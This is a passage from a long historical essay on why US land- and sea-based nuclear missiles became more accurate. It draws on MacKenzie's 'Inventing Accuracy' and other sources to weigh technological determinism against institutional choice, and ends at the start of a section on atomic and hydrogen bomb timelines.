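The accelerometers also have to keep pointing in known directions while the missile tilts and rolls. *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile* (2024) describes how the Minuteman III does this. Three accelerometers sit at right angles to one another on a small platform, called the stable platform, which can swivel inside two frames of beryllium, a light and rigid metal. Gyroscopes on the platform contain fast-spinning rotors that keep their direction in space. If the platform starts to turn with the missile, the gyroscopes detect the movement and motors turn the frames to cancel it.

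Small faults in these instruments produce large misses, because the three main stages burn for only 180 seconds of a flight that lasts about 35 minutes. If the accelerometers put the missile's speed off by one metre per second when the warhead separates, half an hour of coasting turns that error into a miss of about 1.8 kilometres. An error in forward speed causes an even larger miss, because a faster warhead also stays up longer. The website Nuclear Weapon Archive gives Minuteman III a speed of 6.7 kilometres per second, so an error of one metre per second is 0.015 percent. To keep the drift from this error below 100 metres, the guidance system has to get the speed right to about one part in 120,000.

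Angles matter just as much. On a flight a quarter of the way round the globe, a sideways aiming error of one sixtieth of a degree moves the point of impact by a nautical mile (1,852 metres).

Much of the engineering went into reducing or correcting small errors. Ball bearings create friction, so the gyroscope rotors in Minuteman spun on a thin film of hydrogen gas. The platform could not be made perfectly square, so in later models it flipped over every 15 minutes to measure its errors from the opposite side, and the computer corrected for them. For Minuteman I, crews found north by sighting on the Pole Star from outside the silo, carried the angle inside through a long series of survey measurements, and turned the whole missile to face its target. Minuteman II and III had a gyrocompass, which finds north from the Earth's rotation, and only their platforms had to turn. The guidance system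 of a Minuteman III contained over 17,000 parts and cost $510,000, or about $4.5 million in 2024 dollars.

### What accuracy is good for

Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which they expect half of the warheads to land. If the misses scatter around the target in a bell curve, the share that lands outside a circle of radius r is 0.5^((r/CEP)^2). At a radius of one CEP half of the warheads fall outside, and at two CEPs only one sixteenth do. The lethal radius (LR) is the distance within which the explosion destroys a particular target, so the chance that a warhead destroys it is:

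kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)^2)

Raising LR/CEP from 1 to 2 raises this chance from 50 percent to about 94 percent.

How much better accuracy helps depends on the target. A one-megaton explosion wrecks ordinary buildings up to about six kilometres away. For a missile with a CEP of two kilometres, LR/CEP is therefore 3 and the kill probability is 99.8 percent, so perfect guidance would add almost nothing. A concrete silo sunk in the ground is much harder to destroy. If the same explosion destroys a silo only within 400 metres, LR/CEP is 0.2 and the kill probability is under 3 percent.

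Strategists distinguish countercity targeting, which aims nuclear weapons at cities, from counterforce targeting, which aims them at the enemy's forces. Counterforce targeting needs high accuracy. It also worries people more in a crisis, because a country that can destroy its enemy's missiles in their silos may be tempted to strike first, and the enemy may be tempted to launch early rather than lose its missiles.

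The accuracy of a weapon and its yield (Y), or explosive energy, both affect its chance of destroying a silo. The lethal radius of a blast grows only with the cube root of the yield, because the energy has to spread through a volume. Substituting this into the kill formula leaves one quantity that depends on the weapon, the lethality measure K:

K = Y^(2/3) / CEP^2

Here the yield is in megatons and the CEP in nautical miles. Halving the CEP multiplies K by four. The yield would have to increase eightfold to produce the same gain, since 8^(2/3) is 4.

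The next table applies both formulas to successive American land-based missiles. The CEP of Minuteman II comes from the encyclopaedia article *Minuteman missile*, and those of Minuteman III come from Nuclear Weapon Archive. The figures for Minuteman I and MX are round numbers because public estimates vary. The last column assumes that the target is the silo described above, that the missile works, and that its misses centre on the target.

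| Missile | In service | Yield of each warhead | CEP | K | Chance of destroying the silo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman I | 1962 | 1 megaton | about 2,000 m | 0.9 | 3% |
| Minuteman II | 1965 | 1.2 megatons | 480 m | 17 | 42% |
| Minuteman III, first warhead | 1970 | 0.17 megatons | 280 m | 13 | 35% |
| Minuteman III, later warhead | about 1980 | 0.35 megatons | 220 m | 35 | 68% |
| MX | 1986 | 0.3 megatons | about 100 m | 150 | 99% |

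Each warhead on the first Minuteman III was less likely to destroy a silo than the single warhead of Minuteman II, but the missile carried three, which could strike different targets, an arrangement called MIRV. Three warheads aimed at the same silo would have had a 73 percent chance of destroying it. In effect, the Air Force used some of its gain in accuracy to replace one large warhead with three small ones. The MX carried ten. On the table's assumptions, one MX could destroy nearly ten enemy missiles in their silos, which is why it looked like a first-strike weapon.

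### Draper and the sceptics

In the 1940s it was unclear whether anyone could navigate long distances by inertial instruments because, as Einstein had pointed out, nobody inside a closed box can tell acceleration from gravity. If the platform holding the accelerometers in a windowless aircraft tilts slightly, they register part of the upward force supporting the aircraft as forward acceleration. A tilt of one sixtieth of a degree, left uncorrected for an hour, produces a position error of about 18 kilometres.

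The solution is to calculate the direction of gravity instead of sensing it. The platform starts level on the ground, and gyroscopes hold it steady. For every nautical mile the aircraft covers, the computer tilts the platform by one sixtieth of a degree to keep it level with the curving Earth. The German engineer Max Schuler had worked out in the 1920s that the vertical found by a device tuned this way swings around the true vertical once every 84 minutes, so the error does not keep growing. The task is easier for a missile, because its crew can level the platform in the silo and the engines then burn for only a few minutes.

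Charles Stark Draper, an engineer at MIT, did more than anyone else to overcome the doubts. *How Doc Draper Became the Father of Inertial Guidance* (Hattis, 2019) describes how his laboratory developed a gyroscopic gunsight for warships. Manufacturers made about 100,000 of them, and in one battle in October 1942 the gunsight helped the battleship South Dakota shoot down 32 aircraft. Hattis works at the laboratory, which is now named after Draper, and plainly admires him, but the gunsight helps explain why officers believed Draper's promises after the war.

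The physicist George Gamow, who sat on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, was among those who did not believe them. He said the military was wasting money on something impossible. Koch and Chanoch (2011), in a student paper also called *Inventing Accuracy*, retell MacKenzie's account of what followed. Draper, who was on the same board, arranged a classified conference and invited Gamow along with every group the Air Force was paying to work on the problem. Gamow did not come. People took his absence as an admission that he was wrong, and the funding continued.

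The conference decided who got the money, but Draper still had to build something that worked. In 1949 his team test-flew a two-ton navigation system called FEBE, which still used a star as a reference. Its successor, SPIRE, used no outside reference at all. On 7 February 1953 it steered a B-29 bomber on autopilot from Massachusetts to Los Angeles, and Draper's team presented the results at a symposium the next day. The flight showed that the sceptics were wrong about the physics, which Draper's prestige could not have changed. But he would probably not have had the money to prove them wrong by 1953 if the Air Force had listened to them.

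Koch and Chanoch conclude that inertial guidance was mainly Draper's achievement. MacKenzie gives much more credit to other groups, including the Germans who had guided the V-2 rocket with gyroscopes and the American firm Autonetics, which worked on inertial navigation and built the Minuteman computers. Because several capable groups were working on inertial navigation, somebody would very likely have made it work without Draper, just as different people independently came up with the inventions that Barnett and colleagues cite. His influence is clearer in what happened next, when the Air Force had to decide what to use the instruments for.

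### From indifference to counterforce

In the 1950s, the Air Force chose Draper's inertial guidance for its early long-range missiles, although radio guidance was more accurate. In radio guidance, a ground station tracks the missile by radar and sends it corrections while the engines burn. Supporters of inertial guidance pointed out that an enemy could jam the signals or destroy the station, and argued that accuracy was not very important. The war plan at the time was a single enormous blow against the Soviet Union, for which missing by a mile or so made little difference.

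Many of its supporters had studied under Draper, who had set up a graduate programme at MIT. MacKenzie calls this network of officers and specialists the "guidance mafia". Its members later pushed accuracy to extremes, but they began by arguing that accuracy did not matter much. Their first success is hard to reconcile with the idea that missiles naturally become more accurate, because the Air Force gave up a more accurate option for a system that an enemy could not disrupt.

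The Air Force began to care about accuracy when it needed a new purpose for its missiles. By 1960 the Navy was putting Polaris missiles on submarines, which an enemy could hardly find. *Minuteman missile* summarises an argument from that period that Polaris would be far better than Minuteman if the only aim was to threaten the Soviet population. By 1961 the Air Force was turning Minuteman towards counterforce, or attacks on the enemy's forces, for which the early Polaris was too inaccurate. Besides rivalry with the Navy, the Air Force had the reason that destroying Soviet missiles before launch might have saved American cities. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also generally preferred an offensive plan of this kind.

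The guidance system then improved with each model. The earlier computer had filled half of a cylinder 74 centimetres across. For Minuteman II, Autonetics replaced it with one that an engineer could hold in his hands, and the designers rebuilt the stable platform. The Minuteman III computer had about twice the storage, though memory was so tight that programmers dropped features to save 47 words. Early Minuteman missiles steered back towards a path that engineers had calculated beforehand. The more powerful computers could solve more of the equations of motion in flight, which improved accuracy and made it easier to change targets. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, argued publicly for plans that would let a president strike a limited set of military targets, which gave accuracy a political justification as well.

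The MX took this furthest. In its guidance unit, the Advanced Inertial Reference Sphere, the gyroscopes and accelerometers sat in a beryllium ball that floated in liquid inside a closed shell and could turn in any direction without pivoting frames. The design continued Draper's long pursuit of extreme precision, but the contractor, Northrop, had serious trouble manufacturing it. This precision depended on craft skills that blueprints could not fully describe, so engineers from the manufacturers spent long periods at Draper's laboratory learning them.

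### The same physics in aircraft

Aircraft designers started from much the same instruments, but most buyers of inertial systems for aircraft, civil and military, accepted an error of about one nautical mile per hour of flight. MacKenzie calls this part of the industry the mile-per-hour market. After seven hours over the Atlantic, an airliner with such a system would be about seven nautical miles from its calculated position, close enough for the crew to pick up radio beacons and correct the error. The airlines had little reason to pay for more precision. They wanted cheap, small, reliable systems that manufacturers could produce in quantity.

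An error of a mile an hour corresponds roughly to a gyroscope that drifts by one sixtieth of a degree an hour. Such a gyroscope would be useless in a missile that had to find north for itself. A gyrocompass finds north by detecting the Earth's rotation, which is 15 degrees an hour. In the northern United States, an uncorrected drift of one sixtieth of a degree an hour would make its reading of north wrong by about a tenth of a degree. A missile aimed with that error at a target a quarter of the way round the globe would miss by more than five nautical miles.

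Aircraft navigation had its own technological revolution, which took a different path from that of missile guidance. In Draper's gyroscopes, the casing around the rotor floated in a dense fluid, which made them very accurate but difficult and expensive to produce. Engineers wanted an alternative with no moving parts, and they found it in a 1913 experiment by the French physicist Georges Sagnac. He sent two beams of light in opposite directions around a spinning table to try to prove the existence of the ether, the substance then supposed to carry light waves. The beam traveling with the rotation has slightly farther to go, so the pattern the beams make when they meet shifts as the table turns.

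According to MacKenzie, three people independently realized between 1959 and 1961 that a laser could turn this into a practical instrument. Rotating a laser gyroscope produces a difference in frequency between its two beams, which the device can measure over a much shorter path. A prototype first detected rotation on 7 January 1963. A practical version clearly succeeded in tests twelve years later, and Boeing then adopted it for its 757 and 767 airliners.

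MacKenzie does not think the laser gyroscope won purely on merit, since firms that expected it to win invested in it and so helped improve it. *Machines and Us*, Livingstone's review of MacKenzie's essays, mentions Boeing's wish to look technologically advanced as one reason the company chose it. What matters for the comparison with missiles is that aircraft adopted a radically new component and their position error still grew by roughly a mile for each hour of flight. Buyers took the improvement in reliability instead.

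### Why the accuracy trend lasted

MacKenzie explains the accuracy trend as an institution, which lasts because people have an interest in it and expect it to continue. Draper's laboratory predicted that it could build a better instrument. The Air Force had seen earlier predictions come true and now had a use for accuracy, so it paid for the work and planned its next missile around the result. Firms built clean rooms and trained specialists. When the missile met its accuracy target, the prediction was confirmed, and many people's jobs depended on building another missile. The predictions were therefore self-fulfilling, like the forecasts for supercomputers, except that one customer, the Air Force, did most of the buying.

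Some people believed that very accurate missiles were dangerous because they could make a first strike attractive. MacKenzie says that these people often felt unable to oppose greater accuracy because they assumed that it was inevitable and that no arms control agreement could stop it. He argues that their failure to resist helped make it possible. This part of his explanation is hard to test. People who say years later that resistance seemed pointless may be describing a real belief or making an excuse, and some of those who kept quiet would have lost the argument anyway.

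MacKenzie found that the services usually described better guidance as "modernisation", which made a change of strategy look like routine maintenance. Replacing missiles that could destroy cities with ones that could destroy silos was a decision about what kind of nuclear war to prepare for, and Congress might have examined it more closely if officials had described it that way.

### Would accuracy have improved anyway?

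Physics explains a good deal about how accurate missiles became. It made inertial navigation possible, made each further gain harder, and left some errors that no gyroscope could remove, such as those from wind and uneven wear on the warhead as it comes back through the atmosphere. But physical limits don't explain why aircraft navigation stopped at an error of a mile per hour of flight while missile guidance kept improving. Designers of aircraft systems knew that greater precision was possible, but their customers did not want to pay for it.

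Physics limited the Air Force's options more once it had chosen counterforce, so that goal was much more contingent than the pursuit of accuracy that followed. Without better guidance, a Minuteman II would have needed a warhead of more than 30 megatons to match the K of an MX warhead, and no missile of its size could have lifted one. Anyone who wanted to destroy silos with fairly small missiles had to make them more accurate.

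The objection about components is stronger, because computers became smaller and more capable throughout these years, and a guidance computer with more memory can correct more errors whatever strategy the missile serves. Some improvement would probably have come with little extra effort. But the missile programmes helped to produce those components. Texas Instruments made 22 kinds of integrated circuit specially for Minuteman II. Minuteman and the Apollo Moon programme together bought hundreds of thousands of chips, which forced manufacturers to raise their quality and persuaded other buyers that chips were practical. According to Hattis, Draper's laboratory took 60 percent of American integrated circuit production in 1963 for Apollo alone.

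Chips had many potential customers, so somebody would have developed them without Minuteman, though perhaps later. The finest gyroscopes and accelerometers are much less likely to have been developed anyway, because hardly anyone outside the missile and submarine programmes needed instruments that good. Without a counterforce strategy, Minuteman would therefore probably still have become noticeably more accurate than the 1962 model, thanks to better computers and calibration, but would not have reached 100 metres. Nobody can say with confidence how accurate it would have become. Aircraft are an imperfect guide, because a pilot can correct an inertial system by radio near the destination and a warhead of that era could not.

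Military competition explains why the United States wanted nuclear missiles much better than it explains why it wanted them to land within 100 metres. A determinist could accept the history above and still argue that the competition Dafoe describes made the demand for accuracy inevitable, because two hostile powers with missiles in silos will each want to be able to destroy the other's. The Air Force's behaviour fits that account fairly well. But the Navy faced the same Soviet Union and was content for years with submarine missiles that could hit only cities and other soft targets. The United States had what Dafoe's mechanism would count as a good substitute for accuracy, since it could deter an attack with submarines that would survive it, whether or not its land-based missiles could destroy a silo. Supporters of counterforce replied that this substitute was incomplete, because a threat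 to destroy Moscow would not be believable in a small war, but it still made accuracy less necessary.

Congress paid for the improvements in accuracy and could also limit them. The Air Force wanted at least 100 MX missiles, but Congress objected to the plans for basing them and allowed only 50. StrategyPage's *Strategic Weapons* (2008) reports that the Air Force retired the last of them around 2005 to help meet disarmament commitments. No American land-based missile since the MX has been much more accurate. There was little left to gain, since a warhead with a 99 percent chance of destroying a silo can hardly do better, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the reason to try.

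The United States has kept most of the missile accuracy it paid for. In 1990 MacKenzie argued that accuracy could be "uninvented" if the organisations and skills behind it disappeared, but the Air Force replaced the Minuteman III guidance system in the early 2000s. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Design Characteristics of United States Missiles* (2012) gives the missile's CEP as 100 to 200 metres. Some Minutemen now carry warheads from the retired MX missiles.

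## Missile accuracy at sea and abroad, and how it was measured

The US Navy was content for years with missiles that could threaten only cities, even though Draper's laboratory designed guidance systems for it too. If physics alone had determined the rate of progress, everyone who built long-range missiles would have improved their accuracy along roughly the same curve.

### Polaris and the choice of cities

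The Navy almost designed its Polaris missile to destroy hardened targets rather than cities. Rear Admiral William Raborn, who ran the Polaris office, was a naval aviator and a religious man who disliked the idea of burning cities. On 11 January 1957 he told the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence, that Polaris would be able to destroy "even a very hard target". His engineers were considering a device that would sight on stars to make it accurate enough. The council wanted a deterrent and gave Polaris a lower funding priority than any other long-range missile. Four days later Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, overruled Raborn. Civilian analysts working for the Navy had just recommended a missile for destroying Soviet cities, above all Moscow, and thought a CEP of four miles (half the missiles landing within four miles of the target) would be good enough.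 Burke based the programme on their recommendations.

Miraglia, in *Nuclear strategy and the development of military technology*, reconstructs these events from declassified documents. He found that the office kept a small accuracy project going as a backup until about 1964. By then almost everyone who had worked on the early plans had left. Most of the former leaders whose interviews he used believed the programme had always been about targeting cities.

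The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960. According to Naval Gazing's *NWAS Polaris Part 3*, engineers expected the missile to land within about two nautical miles of its target, which was accurate enough for a 600-kiloton warhead aimed at a city. The Navy based its strategy on this modest accuracy. In 1959 it argued that being able to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet population centres was enough to deter an attack, and that 45 Polaris submarines could come close to providing that ability. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* notes that the proposal appealed to people who wanted to save money. It would also have greatly reduced the Air Force's role. The government rejected the proposal as too risky, but the Navy kept its city-destroying missiles.

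Some gains in accuracy were unplanned. For the third version of Polaris, the A-3, engineers replaced the single warhead with three smaller ones, all aimed at the same target, and ejected them sideways to save weight. Sideways ejection kept the warheads clear of the exhaust and, to the engineers' surprise, made them more accurate.

### Sighting on a star

Silos don't move, so the Air Force could survey their positions in advance. A submarine has to work out its position while moving underwater, and any error carries over into the missile's flight.

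Once above the atmosphere, a missile can correct much of this error by sighting a star. Suppose the submarine is one nautical mile east of where its navigators think it is. Straight up is then one sixtieth of a degree away from the direction used by the missile's computer, so the star appears up to that far from its expected position in a small telescope on the guidance platform. The computer works backwards from the discrepancy to correct the course. Engineers call this stellar-inertial guidance.

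The Navy had a chance to use a star-sighting system, promoted by the firm Kearfott, on Poseidon, the successor to Polaris. According to *The Origin of MIRV*, the Navy's missile office received instructions in November 1964 to make the new missile more accurate. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was interested in using the missile against hardened targets. So was a faction of naval officers called the Great Circle Group, who feared that the Navy would lose influence if only the Air Force could destroy silos.

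The missile office resisted adding star sights. MacKenzie explains in *Inventing Accuracy* that they would have made the missile more complicated and perhaps less reliable, crossed the boundary between the office's guidance and navigation branches, and threatened to turn a weapon of retaliation into one for counterforce, meaning attacks on the enemy's own nuclear forces. The office's technical director, Levering Smith, had a reputation as a determined opponent of counterforce. The star-sighting system was cancelled, and Poseidon went to sea in 1971 with purely inertial guidance and up to fourteen small warheads. The office had chosen this design to get past the missile defences around Moscow.

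Star sighting came back a few years later for a different reason. The Navy wanted its next missile, Trident I, to fly 4,000 miles instead of 2,500, so that submarines could hide in far more ocean. Errors grow with distance, and star sighting was a cheap way to keep them at Poseidon's level. It also let submarines come near the surface less often to fix their position. Naval Gazing's *Nuclear Weapons At Sea* (2022) describes how people who wanted the Navy to attack silos then used these changes to challenge the Air Force's monopoly on counterforce.

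James Schlesinger, the defence secretary who had argued for limited strikes on military targets, met the head of the Navy's missile office to press for maximum accuracy. The office estimated that an accuracy programme would cost $1.5 billion, a figure Miraglia thinks was probably exaggerated on purpose. Congress began funding the accuracy work in 1975 and a new missile in 1977. That missile, Trident II (also called D5), went on patrol in 1990.

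The table applies the same formulas, and the same imaginary silo, as the one for land-based missiles.

| Missile | First patrol | Warheads | CEP | K | Chance that one warhead destroys the silo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris A-1 | 1960 | 1 of 600 kilotons | about 3,700 m | 0.2 | under 1% |
| Polaris A-3 | 1964 | 3 of 200 kilotons | about 930 m | 1.4 | 4% |
| Poseidon | 1971 | up to 14 of 40 kilotons | about 460 m | 1.9 | 6% |
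| Trident I | 1979 | 8 of 100 kilotons | about 460 m | 3.5 | 11% |
| Trident II | 1990 | 8 of 475 kilotons | about 120 m | 145 | 99% |

In 1965 the Air Force had a missile with a 42 percent chance of destroying this silo. The Navy had nothing comparable until 1990, so a difference in what the two services wanted led to a gap of about 25 years.

Historians disagree about how to read the last row. Spinardi (2009), in *The US Fleet Ballistic Missile system*, puts Trident II's accuracy at about a hundred yards and regards the whole programme as a drift from deterrence to counterforce that nobody fully controlled. Miraglia argues that the Navy's missile office never really converted to counterforce. It gave Trident II a third stage for extra range when it could have fitted at least two more warheads to each missile, enough for each submarine to hit 48 or more additional targets. It also did little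 to speed up the radio link to submerged submarines, which was too slow for them to switch targets quickly in a war. Miraglia is persuasive about the office's motives, but a Soviet officer responsible for silos would have cared much more about the 99 percent.

### The Soviet Union, France and China

MacKenzie's account of Soviet guidance is less certain than his account of American guidance, because Western knowledge of the Soviet side came mostly from intercepted signals, radar and satellite photographs. It still shows a different style of engineering. Soviet designers built on German wartime work. Their onboard computers were weak, so they chose steering methods that needed less calculation in flight. Draper floated the sensitive parts of his instruments in a dense fluid, while Soviet designers supported theirs on pressurized gas. They also found north with a gyrocompass outside the missile,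 whereas Minuteman II and III carried one on board.

The Soviet Union put more of its effort into heavy land-based missiles than the United States did. Former Soviet officials said this was partly because land-based missiles were cheaper and Soviet geography made it hard to deploy submarines, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. A heavy missile can also make up for some inaccuracy with a bigger explosion.

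In the autumn of 1977, the Soviet Union began testing a much more accurate guidance system. Bunn and Tsipis explain that simplified calculations then seemed to prove that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy most American land-based missiles in a first strike. Using Soviet figures found in archives after the Cold War, *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn’t* (Podvig, 2008) shows that American intelligence had substantially overestimated the accuracy of the improved missiles. Soviet planners put their CEP at 350 to 400 metres.

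A hypothetical attack shows how much such a mistake matters. Suppose the Soviet Union aims two half-megaton warheads at each of 1,000 silos like the one in the table. About 30 silos survive if the CEP is 200 metres and about 420 if it is 400 metres, each with a missile that can be fired back.

Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union was never able to carry out a successful first strike and probably never tried to gain that ability. This supports the determinist view a little, because Soviet accuracy improved even though, on his reading, the strategy was to retaliate. It also supports MacKenzie's view, because Soviet missiles were still several times less accurate than the MX when the MX entered service.

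France and China had even less use for accuracy. France kept 18 missiles in silos, each with one warhead. Even perfect guidance would not have let it disarm a country with well over a thousand silos, so France aimed to do unacceptable damage to cities. China's small force had a similar purpose. MacKenzie concludes that their doctrines, budgets and small arsenals all made counterforce implausible. These causes are hard to separate, since a richer France might have wanted a different doctrine. The US Navy is better evidence because it had the money and engineers to pursue accuracy but did not want it.

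### How anyone knew

No country has fired a nuclear missile at an enemy's silo, so engineers estimate a missile's CEP from tests. American crews fire missiles with dummy warheads from California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, and instruments there record where the warheads fall. During the flight, the missile radios back telemetry, the readings from its own instruments. Analysts use these readings to estimate how much each cause contributed to the miss, and list the results in an error budget.

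Independent errors partly cancel out, so the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the gyroscopes contribute 60 metres, the accelerometers 50, the gravity map 40 and re-entry 50, the total is about 101 metres. A perfect gravity map would cut it only to 93, so improving accuracy means working on every source of error at once.

The gravity map is necessary because mountains and dense rock make the Earth's pull uneven, which draws a missile slightly off course. For submarines, the Navy also needed gravity measurements for the oceans. It used a satellite called Geosat to measure the height of the sea surface, which is slightly higher where gravity is stronger.

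Critics doubted that these tests predicted how missiles would perform in a war. American missiles would fly north over the Arctic in wartime, but crews tested them westwards over the Pacific. The United States has only once launched a ballistic missile from a submarine and exploded its nuclear warhead at the end of its flight, in a 1962 Polaris test called Frigate Bird. The following year, the Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, and the Air Force general Curtis LeMay doubted that missiles would be as dependable as their supporters claimed.

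In the early 1980s the argument turned to bias. CEP describes how widely warheads scatter, but the middle of the scatter may be off target, for example because the gravity map is wrong along a route no missile has flown. In the earlier table, an MX warhead with a CEP of 100 metres had a 99 percent chance of destroying the silo. If the whole pattern shifts by 200 metres, the chance falls to about 73 percent. Defenders of the missiles could answer that the route was hardly unknown, since satellites had mapped gravity over the Arctic too, but only test flights along it could have settled the matter.

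A missile's published accuracy could depend on how the test equipment was calibrated. Early figures put the CEP of Polaris A-3 at 1.2 miles. During a later series of tests, the Navy's missile office calibrated its monitoring equipment more favourably, and the published figure became half a mile. Miraglia concludes that it is hard to know how accurate the missile was.

MacKenzie thinks accuracy figures are facts, not fictions, but that people produce them with instruments, assumptions and agreed procedures, each of which opponents can challenge. *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006), a student essay from MIT, describes one of his best examples, in which people used the same doubts about missile accuracy to argue for keeping bombers, for cancelling the MX, for radio guidance and for larger warheads.

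### The certainty trough

MacKenzie noticed that the people with the fewest doubts about missile accuracy were those who managed missile programmes or planned for the missiles' use. They were committed to the technology but did not have to produce the evidence for it. The engineers who tested gyroscopes and analysed flights were fairly uncertain, because they knew about the awkward results and the assumptions behind the published figures. Critics who distrusted the whole enterprise, such as supporters of rival weapons, were very uncertain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the managers and planners fall in a dip between the engineers and the critics, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

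The pattern is plausible, but his evidence for it comes mainly from interviews in one field, and the pattern is easy to apply too broadly. Engineers can also be overconfident about their own work, and people closest to the evidence can have mistaken doubts. Trident II's flight tests have been very consistent, and the confident managers may have been right about that missile.

### Slowing accuracy down

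If accuracy depends on tests, limiting tests might limit accuracy. MacKenzie thought a ban on flight testing could work even if engineers' knowledge stayed the same, because officials would gradually trust the figures less. Someone planning to destroy 1,000 silos with one MX warhead each would expect about 7 to survive if the 99 percent figure is right, but about 270 would survive if there were an undetected bias of 200 metres. The same bias would hardly matter to someone planning to retaliate against cities, so uncertainty discourages a first strike much more than it weakens deterrence. A ban would also have been fairly easy to check, since radars and satellites can detect long-range missile tests.

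Loukissas complains that MacKenzie removes barriers to political intervention without showing how anyone could intervene. Limiting missile tests is a reasonable answer to him, but governments never tried a complete ban, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Experience with nuclear warheads gives some reason for doubt. The United States has not conducted a nuclear test explosion since 1992, yet its officials still express confidence in their warheads on the basis of computer simulations and laboratory experiments. MacKenzie saw this possibility, remarking that what matters is how valid people believe a simulation to be. If they believe in it strongly enough, a test ban will not make them much more cautious.

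### What happened after 1990

Satellite navigation is the most serious later challenge to MacKenzie's argument. He thought extreme accuracy depended on rare skills and specialised organisations that might disappear. But a cheap satellite receiver gives a missile with mediocre gyroscopes the outside reference that inertial guidance was designed to do without. In January 2020 Iran, which has never had a laboratory like Draper's, hit individual buildings at an American air base in Iraq with ballistic missiles.

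Long-range nuclear missiles have changed less. The Navy considered satellite guidance for Trident in the 1970s but chose better star sights, which no enemy can jam or shoot down. In 1981 the physicists Richard Garwin and Sidney Drell proposed putting the accurate MX on small diesel submarines near the American coast and guiding it by satellite, with thousands of ground stations as a backup. Garwin later told Miraglia that the idea "was not so much rejected as ignored", because neither service wanted to sponsor it. Satellite navigation made accuracy cheap, but the armed services still decided which missiles would depend on satellites.

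A newer improvement changed the fuze on the Navy's 100-kiloton Trident warheads rather than their guidance. A warhead comes down at a slant, so one flying slightly too far passes over the silo and explodes beyond it. The new fuze measures the warhead's height on the way down and, if the warhead is going to overshoot, sets it off earlier, while it is still close enough to destroy the silo. The CEP stays the same, but many more warheads can destroy their targets. Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017) say in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* that this technology roughly tripled the killing power of American ballistic missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Warhead “Super-Fuze” Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force* puts the share of American submarine warheads able to destroy hardened targets at about 20 percent a decade earlier and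 100 percent by 2017. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Navy no longer needs its heavier warheads for attacking silos.

The fuze is evidence for both sides of the argument. American officials described the programme to the public as maintenance of ageing warheads, as MacKenzie would have predicted from the way the services talked about "modernisation". But the ability to destroy silos kept growing even though the Cold War had ended, Draper was dead and the Air Force had retired its most accurate missile.

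The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that this growth is general. They estimated that an American submarine-launched warhead had a 9 percent chance of destroying a very hard silo in 1985 and an 80 percent chance by 2017. In their view, accurate weapons are making silos a poor way to protect missiles, and better sensors are making submarines and mobile launchers easier to find. Their argument is close to the determinist's position, though most of their evidence on accuracy concerns the United States, which has spent the most on it.

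Evidence from other countries is weaker. Public estimates of the accuracy of the newest Russian and Chinese intercontinental missiles mostly fall between about 100 and 300 metres. Neither government publishes its figures, and American intelligence overestimated Soviet accuracy in the 1970s even though it had much better information than the public has now. If the estimates are roughly right, both countries have come close to the accuracy the United States had reached by the 1980s. China has also built hundreds of new silos since about 2020, and may no longer be content with a small force aimed at cities.

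The paths therefore seem to have differed for decades and then converged. Convergence does not prove that accuracy was inevitable, because the later developments were not independent. Britain has Trident II's accuracy because it buys the missile from the United States, and Russia and China have had to plan against American missiles that can reach their silos. If the Air Force and Schlesinger had wanted less accuracy, other countries would have had less to copy and less to fear. Satellite navigation and better computers would probably still have made high accuracy affordable by the 2000s, so a different American policy could have kept silos safe for perhaps two or three more decades, which would have covered most of the remaining Cold War.

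## How far decisions moved the dates of the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile

The United States could do without very accurate missiles as long as it had submarines that would survive an attack. A substitute for nuclear weapons themselves is much harder to name, which makes them the best historical case for determinism. Physicists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and within 26 years five countries had tested atomic bombs. All five later tested hydrogen bombs, which use an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse and can be hundreds of times more powerful.

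| Country | First atomic bomb test | First hydrogen bomb test above one megaton | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 6.2 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 8 November 1957 | 5.1 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 8.5 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 2.7 |

The order in which countries got the two weapons was not fixed, since France had the atomic bomb more than four years before China but the hydrogen bomb a year after China. Still, once fission was known, somebody was very likely to build both weapons. It is less clear how far any one decision changed the dates.

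### The next independent arrival

One way to estimate how far a country's decision moved the date of a weapon is to look at when the next country tested one. Suppose country A tests a weapon in year 10, and country B, working independently, tests one in year 14. If A had never tried, the world would still have had the weapon by year 14, so A's decision brought it forward by at most four years.

The estimate fails if B was not independent of A. Suppose spies saved B two years of work, and A's success frightened B into starting three years earlier. Without A, B would have finished in year 19 instead of year 14, so A's decision brought the first test forward by nine years. The four-year gap between the two tests, which looked like an upper limit, is then an underestimate.

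A can also slow its rivals down. A third country that gave up its own project to join A's might otherwise have finished before B. In that case, A's decision moved the date by less than it seems.

The estimate also applies only to one country acting alone. If A and B had agreed to stop, the date B actually finished would be no guide to how long the weapon could have been delayed.

### The atomic bomb

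An atomic bomb needs a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Otto Frisch, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls around February 1940 what would happen in a large lump of pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. Physicists had assumed that a bomb would need tons of uranium, but Frisch and Peierls calculated that about a pound of uranium-235 would be enough. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) warned that such a bomb would probably destroy the centre of a big city.

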